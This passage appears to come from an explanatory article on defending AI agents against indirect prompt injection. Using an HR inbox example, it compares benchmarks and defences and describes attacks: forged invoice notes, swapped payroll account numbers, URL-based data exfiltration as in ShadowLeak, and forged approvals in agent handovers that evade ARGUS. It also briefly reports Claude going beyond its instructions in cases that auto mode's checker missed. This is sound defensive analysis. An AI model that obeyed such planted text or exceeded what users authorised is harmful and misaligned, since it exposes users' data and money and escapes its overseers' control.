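Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, which favors defences that fix the plan first. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require a change of plan and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login instruction on a checkout page. ToolFilter, CaMeL and a similar system called DRIFT all lost a great deal of utility on these tasks.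 Two input classifiers, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility almost to zero because they couldn't tell the helpful instructions from the attacks.

CaMeL can greatly reduce utility on AgentDojo as well. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models tested. Those were all small or inexpensive models, which may be worse at writing CaMeL's programs.

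Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups by how much the user left open. In the first, the user lets outside text decide what to do. In another, she names the action but leaves details to be looked up, as with the electricity bill. In the remaining group, she specifies everything. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time in the first group, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the other two.

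Progent, DRIFT and a system called ROPE kept attack success at 11% or below in all three groups, even against attacks adapted to them. On open-ended tasks, much of that protection came from Progent and DRIFT often limiting the agent to reading, because the request named no action for them to permit. A read-only agent can't carry out the attacker's instructions or the tasks on the user's to-do list.

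Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed. These 34 treat the user's request as the only guide to what the agent may do, so they can't support context-dependent tasks on their own, though some can if a person steps in. The review covers papers up to October 2025, and the reviewers assessed each defence by reading how it works rather than running it.

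### Eight defences on AgentPI

Wang and colleagues also ran eight defences on their own test suite, AgentPI, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. Four only change the text the model receives, by repeating the user's request, putting markers around outside text, rewording that text, or warning the model about it. These four preserved the agent's utility but offered little protection. The other four were a tool filter, Task Shield, MELON and Progent.

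Progent and MELON reduced attack success almost to zero when the attacker tried to make the agent call a forbidden tool or abused a file that the user had told the agent to follow. But attack success stayed high when the attacker altered a detail such as an account number, invented a condition, or corrupted a calculation. Wang and colleagues report that neither defence was significantly better than none against these attacks. However, their summary appears to put success at under 50% for false conditions and calculations, compared with over 70% without a defence, though even the lower rate would leave a user badly exposed.

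The defences checked whether the agent was permitted to make a call, and these attacks led it to make permitted calls. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might recognise more of the false conditions and calculations, but it would be no better able to tell whether an account number on an otherwise normal bill was genuine.

The table shows what the four defences cost, with the undefended agent at 100%.

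| Defence | Time | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Task Shield and MELON are slow because they make extra calls to a language model. Progent appears to save time only because it refused so many tasks early. With Progent in place, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks, even when nobody attacked it.

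### Tracing the evidence behind an action

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues published in May 2026, lets the agent act on what it reads, provided the evidence for each action holds up. It does this in five steps:

1. ARGUS records the user's request as trusted and derives three limits on the task from it. Later text can fill in missing details, but it can't change the kind of task or how far it extends.
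2. When the agent reads a document, a language model divides the text into passages and labels each as benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing trustworthy supports.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages it came from.
4. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same action.
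5. ARGUS compares the action with the limits from the first step. If the action passes, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, ARGUS blocks it and returns a hint so that the agent can try again.

ARGUS allows the $120 payment to the electricity company because the user asked the agent to pay this bill and the amount and account number come from benign passages. The second payment relies on the service-charge note. Nothing else the agent has read supports that charge, so ARGUS labels the note anomalous and blocks the payment.

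Nothing else the agent has read supports the $120 either, except the user's decision to have this bill paid. A language model still has to judge which parts of a document belong there, much as an input classifier does, but it has far more information to go on. Most of the protection depends on that judgement. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling step, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, almost as high as with no defence.

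AgentLure's 320 cases combine 40 context-dependent tasks with eight kinds of attack. Both the agent and ARGUS used GPT-4o-mini. In the table, ACE is another defence that fixes an outline plan first. The third column gives the share of attack-free tasks in which the defence blocked something.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean utility | Wrongly blocked | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | n/a | 1.00× |
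| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 0.81× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 1.27× |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 12.5% | 1.26× |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 2.88× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 1.24× |

ARGUS has the best balance of security and usefulness here, although its lead in usefulness is small. It completed 35 of the 40 tasks (87.5%), compared with 32 each for ACE and DRIFT and 37 for the undefended agent. Its advantage over MELON is much clearer, because MELON completed only 26 tasks, although it let through five attacks compared with 12 for ARGUS.

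Stopping an attack often didn't save the user's task, so an attacker who fails to steal money may still be able to keep a bill from being paid. In the attacked cases, the agent completed the user's task only 34.1% of the time with ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

### What an informed attacker can do to ARGUS

For the adaptive test, the four people who had built AgentLure rewrote their own attacks. They had ARGUS's full design, its prompts, and a record of why it had blocked each original attack. Attack success rose from 3.8% (12 cases) to 5.9% (19 cases).

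Most of the increase came from messages one agent sends another when handing over a task, where success rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Such a message normally reports what the user wants, so a false claim about permission doesn't look out of place. The same could be true of a colleague's email saying the manager has already approved something.

The attackers knew a great deal about ARGUS, but they submitted only one final version of each attack. The program that Nasr and colleagues used against filters could keep revising its attacks. The 5.9% is therefore probably well below what a patient attacker could achieve.

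Weng and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack that ARGUS can't detect, even in principle. If the attacker forges the whole invoice, his account number is the only one the agent has. Every detail of the payment then traces back to a document that looks consistent, and ARGUS releases the money. They recommend signed records and checks on who issued an invoice, which would give the agent evidence from a source other than the attacker.

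ARGUS also audits only actions that change something and lets the agent read freely. In ShadowLeak, the agent leaked the employee's details by opening a web page, which most people would call reading. A company using ARGUS would need to audit every request to an outside address too.

### When outside text should influence an action

Several other defences from 2026 measure how much outside text influenced the agent's proposed action, on the theory that strong influence is a sign of attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. Suppose a user asks her agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give the account number. The agent has to look it up, so the result strongly influences a payment that the user authorised.

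Researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent took the same authorised action, but a necessary detail came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. They scored each action with a method based on CausalArmor, a published defence that compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. In all 24 pairs, the action scored as more like an attack when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the method flagged no authorised actions, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

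Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct CausalArmor's score because its code wasn't available, so the result may not apply exactly to the original. They ran a related defence, AttriGuard, directly. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, in full runs of an agent given conflicting outside text, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 17 in 70 to 2 in 70. Blocking an action sometimes led the agent to find the right one on its next attempt, so counting blocks alone would have understated AttriGuard's benefit.

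*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses influence to decide what to clean up instead of what to block. It reruns the agent's latest decision after removing instructions from the outside text but leaving the facts. If the proposed action changes, the agent continues from the cleaned text. No attack succeeded in tests on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 76.1% of users' tasks while under attack. The cleaning should remove the note about a service charge, because it asks for a payment. It might well leave a false account number in place, because that is written as a fact.

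A model's internal activity can also indicate whether it has just read an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect this in eight open models. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and standing instructions absent from training. The models often obeyed the injection anyway. When the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning, which cut attack success on one Qwen model from 34.6% to zero.

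That is an impressive result for an addition that takes little compute, but the probe only detects whether the agent has read an injection. In the electricity bill example, we also need to know whether the user authorised the payment. If only the account number on the bill has been changed, the model may process it like a genuine bill, leaving the probe with nothing to detect.

In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, then traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from outside text, the system either removes it or asks the user. In one set of simulated web tasks, this reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 8.5%. For a job such as completing every to-do item in an email, they argue that the only secure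 approach is for the user to mark the email as trusted. The HR manager would then have to read each message about a new starter and mark it as trusted before her agent could act on it, even though she had hoped to delegate that reading.

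## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI models agent security on the job of a customer service worker who issues refunds for her employer. Customers might falsely claim that last month's refund never arrived, or make threats. The employer expects some of these attempts to succeed, so its software flags likely phishing emails and enforces a cap on refunds that applies even when she has been deceived.

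OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would work under, and to build those. The HR manager's agent may be most like a temp on their first day. The manager might let a temp read the inbox and draft replies, but she wouldn't let one send personnel records to an outside server just because someone emailed to say it was fine.

### Sources and sinks in an HR inbox

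Source-sink analysis turns this advice into a procedure. The developer lists every place where someone else's text can reach the agent and every action that could do harm, then works out which combinations are dangerous. An HR inbox assistant might have these sources:

| Source | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Email from outside | Anyone who knows the address |
| Attachments, such as CVs | Any job applicant |
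| Web pages | Anyone with a website |
| Internal email | Any employee, or a thief with an employee's password |
| The agent's stored notes | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier |

It might have these sinks:

| Sink | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Opening a web address | Any data the agent adds to the address |
| Showing an image from the web | The same, without a click |
| Sending email | Anything the agent puts in the message |
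| Sharing a file | The whole file |
| Updating a payroll record | Someone's salary |

That makes 25 pairs. The first four sinks can carry data out of the company, so 20 of the pairs allow a leak if the agent can also read something worth stealing. ShadowLeak paired an outside email with a web address, and EchoLeak paired an outside email with an image.

Removing a source would close four of the 20 leaks, and removing a sink would close five. More importantly, mail from strangers, a source, is a large part of the manager's job, but she would hardly miss images from the web, a sink. Cutting off sources also doesn't protect against honest errors. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, an accident can have the same effect as an attack, for example when an out-of-date file steers the agent.

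### Two rules for combining abilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three, and an agent that can read email already has the first two. Vendors usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the external communication. Willison worries that they can't do this for people who connect tools from several suppliers themselves.

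Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

"Change something" makes this rule broader than Willison's, which covers only data theft. Meta works through the options for an email assistant, and they translate to the HR manager's case as follows:

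| What the agent gives up | Meta's version | Effect on the HR manager |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders. | It ignores job applicants. |
| Private data | It runs without real data, for instance in a test environment. | It can't look up a new starter. |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft. | Some replies wait for her. |

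Only the last option leaves her with a useful assistant. Willison (2026) likewise considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of his three elements to restrict.

Removing an agent's access to private data also leaves some risk. Meta writes that an injection would then have no meaningful impact, which is true in a test environment, but an agent that can send mail from the manager's real account could still send phishing messages to her colleagues. The rule prevents this only if the developer counts the account itself as a sensitive system.

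An agent can switch between options during a session if it does so in a safe order. For example, it could look up visa rules on the open web before it has seen any private data, then permanently lose its outside connections when it opens the personnel files. A malicious web page might still mislead it, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

### Fewer permissions and fewer destinations

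Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The UK's NCSC recommends a strict version for language models, in which a model has no more privileges than the people or systems interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's access, so it couldn't open the employee's record whatever the sender claimed. The same restriction would stop it from checking whether a genuine new starter's contract was ready.

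A looser version would let the agent read only the messages about new starters. This limit would not have prevented the theft in ShadowLeak, because the employee's name and address were in such a message. But it would have kept the attacker out of the rest of the mailbox, which matters if the attacker asks for salaries in the next email.

A list of approved destinations would have stopped ShadowLeak, because the attacker's server wouldn't have been on it. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested such a list on agents running older models. The agents held a made-up secret, and their tools recorded what they tried to send without sending it. Some models that refused direct requests for the secret gave it away when a web page presented the transfer as a routine technical step. The list necessarily blocked every leak, because the software rejects any unlisted destination even when the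 model has been deceived. Another guard, which searched outgoing text for the secret, failed when the secret was disguised in a way the guard wasn't built to detect.

The list of approved recipients also blocks legitimate email, because an HR department writes to new people every week. An exception that lets the agent reply to anyone who has written in would approve the attacker as soon as his email arrived.

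An approved site can also pass data on to one that isn't approved, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. OpenAI similarly argues against relying on lists of trusted sites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

### Safe Url

OpenAI's own check, called Safe Url, looks at the exact web address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how it works:

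1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and lets her decide.

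An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. In ShadowLeak, the agent built the address by attaching the employee's details, so no crawler could have recorded it. Safe Url should therefore block a request like this or show it to the user. It now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, as well as browsing in Atlas.

OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* gives the technical details. Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, reviewed the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He calls the check a significant improvement but not a "silver bullet". Small amounts of information can still get out, and the check protects only products whose developers have installed it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's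 Mac and iPhone apps.

In January 2026, Radware (2026) disclosed ZombieAgent, a follow-up to ShadowLeak that exploited a new flaw in the existing guardrails, so the first fix had not stopped this kind of theft.

Safe Url also covers only web addresses. If the fake compliance email had asked the agent to reply with the employee's details, the agent would have needed a separate control on its email tool.

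### Lockdown Mode and sandboxes

Users who want a stricter limit can switch off most of the sinks at once with Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI launched for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages.

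ShadowLeak couldn't run in Lockdown Mode, because it needed Deep Research, which the mode disables. Even if an ordinary chat followed the instructions in the same email, it could read only a stored page, so the attacker's server would receive nothing. The email would still reach the model and could distort its answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that no data will leak, partly because data may leave through connected apps. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable those apps, so an administrator has to decide which ones staff can use and what each may do.

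Willison likes the design because the restrictions are fixed in software and don't depend on an AI that an attacker could manipulate. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

It is unclear whether the HR manager should use Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as unnecessary for most people and gives executives and security teams as examples of those who need it. The help page recommends it more broadly, for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, such as an HR department. But a manager who wants an agent to work through her inbox would lose that agent. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and they will be most tempted to when they want the features that ShadowLeak exploited.

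A milder restriction is a sandbox, a closed environment where code can run without freely reaching the network or the rest of the computer. OpenAI uses one to run the small applications that ChatGPT builds, and asks the user before allowing unexpected communication. That would help if a fake HR email got the agent to write a program that sends records out. It would do much less to restrict the agent's email tool, which has to reach the outside world to work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in programming work, where sandboxing is safe but every new ability needs its own configuration, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

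### The output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks

A company can also inspect the model's output before it goes anywhere. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a database access ID, in the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract the secrets. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and rewrote its best attempts after each round.

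A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained and less for the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. The table shows when each defence first allowed a score of 0.9, the total for all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
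| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing a piece of the system prompt. In repeated runs, Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with the filter alone or combined with the other defences. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would be 30,000, so the total is uncertain.)

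They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which is true of each one alone. But when they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the attacker never got one in a form the scoring could recognise.

The scoring also limits what the zero result can prove because, like the filter, it checked only for exact text. A response that encoded or reworded a secret would have passed the filter and been scored as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

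Such a filter is also harder to use in an office inbox. The chatbot had three secrets that its developers could list in advance, and it never had a good reason to reveal any of them. The HR manager's agent handles thousands of private facts and has to share most of them with someone. An employee's home address belongs in a message to the payroll company but not in one to a stranger, so a filter that looks only at the text would have to block both or allow both. Deep and colleagues also tested a different kind of attack, in which the attacking model sent its messages straight to the chatbot, and did not test instructions hidden in email.

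An HR department could still use an output filter to block information that should never be sent in a message, such as passwords. For a home address, the software would also need to check the recipient.

### Users who approve without reading

Many of these controls end by asking the user to approve an action. OpenAI tells users to check the details before they confirm, including what information the agent will share. If Deep Research had displayed "Send this employee's name and address to this server?", the HR manager would probably have refused. But the agent in ShadowLeak disguised the data before sending it, so a confirmation request that showed only the finished web address would have given her a meaningless string to approve. The software therefore has to show the original data and the recipient.

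She also has to read the question. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the requests. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it.

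The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, although people who click without reading may reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an HR manager might be more careful with her own staff's records. Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces these requests. Even so, a company whose staff see dozens of confirmation boxes a day shouldn't count on them to stop most attacks.

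When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, however, users rejected 39% of the plans. Many of those rejections were presumably about how to write the software rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The HR manager's agent could collect the morning's outgoing messages into one list, with recipients and contents, for the manager to approve. A home address going to an unknown server would probably stand out more in that list than in the fifty-first pop-up.

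Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second AI model judge the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Having the testers review everything as well would have caught only six more, raising the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so a false claim of approval in an email can't reach it directly.

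The checking model can still misjudge what the user approved. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the checking model missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action it didn't cover. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

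### Checking a claimed approval elsewhere

If an agent has all three of the properties Meta considers risky, Meta accepts either human approval or "another reliable means of validation". When the sender of an email says someone has authorised a request, the most useful validation is to ask that person, or look up the decision, through a channel the sender doesn't control.

The agent can't verify an emailed compliance request by replying or calling the phone number in its signature, because the attacker would answer. It could instead message the head of compliance through the company directory, or look for a matching entry in a system where only authorised managers can record approvals. More safely, the software that stores personnel files could block the release of a record to an outside recipient unless that entry exists, so that even an agent that believed the fake request couldn't obtain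 the record to send.

This differs from an ordinary confirmation, which asks the user whether the agent may go ahead. If the email says that the head of compliance approved the check, the head of compliance knows whether that is true, but the HR manager may not. She might click "yes" because the request looks as plausible to her as it did to the agent.

The method fails if the attacker also controls the second channel, for example with a stolen password that opens both the mailbox and the approval system. It also slows down legitimate requests. An approval given in a corridor leaves no record, so someone has to enter it before the agent can act, and staff will resent this for minor matters such as booking a room. The method is best reserved for sending out personal data, moving money and changing access rights.

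### A changed payroll account

Most of these controls are designed for an attacker who wants data to leave the company. Suppose instead that a manager has asked her agent to keep payroll details up to date. A few days before payday, an email that appears to come from an employee says that he has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent uses the payroll tool for its intended purpose and updates the account, so the employee's next salary goes to the attacker.

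Safe Url doesn't apply to this attack, because the agent never opens a web address. The payroll system is an approved destination, and nothing about the new account number would cause an output filter to block it. The attack falls outside Willison's trifecta, since nobody steals data. Meta's rule does cover it, because the agent changes something after reading a stranger's email.

OpenAI's advice for Lockdown Mode has the same limitation. The help page ranks app actions by how easily they could leak data. It lists a change made through a trusted app as medium risk if only trusted people can see the result. A payroll update fits that description but can cost an employee a month's pay. An administrator who used the ranking as a general guide to safety would underestimate the danger of such changes.

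Ordinary payroll precautions work better here. Someone can call the employee on a number that was on file before the email arrived. The payroll software can also send a notice to his old contact details and hold the new account number until he confirms it. The call takes a few minutes and could prevent the loss of a month's salary, so by the earlier comparison it is worth making unless fraudulent requests are very rare.

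Even then, a deceived agent can misinform the manager, and no limit on its tools will stop her from taking the harmful action herself.

### How much of the agent is left

A company that applied every control to every action would have a slow and expensive search tool. It can keep more of the agent's usefulness by matching the control to the action. For the HR manager, the rules might be:

| Action | Control |
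|---|---|
| Reading mail, drafting replies, booking rooms | None beyond a log |
| Ordering a laptop | A spending cap per order and per month |
| Writing to someone outside the company | She approves the day's messages as one list |
| Sending personal data outside | Approved recipients only, with a recorded approval |
| Changing bank details | A call to the number on file |

Suppose the agent takes 60 actions in a day, including eight messages to outsiders and one change of bank details. Asking her about each action would interrupt her 60 times. Under these rules, she reviews one list of eight messages, and someone makes one phone call.

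The arrangement works only if software outside the model enforces it. Otherwise an attacker can claim that the manager has already approved today's list. Someone also has to sort the actions correctly, and some risky ones look harmless. For example, if the calendar sends invitations to outside guests, an attacker could have the agent book a room and put an employee's address in the meeting notes. The booking tool would then need the same limits as outgoing email. Isolated planning, as in CaMeL, can keep a stranger's text from adding such a step, but only when the task is predictable.
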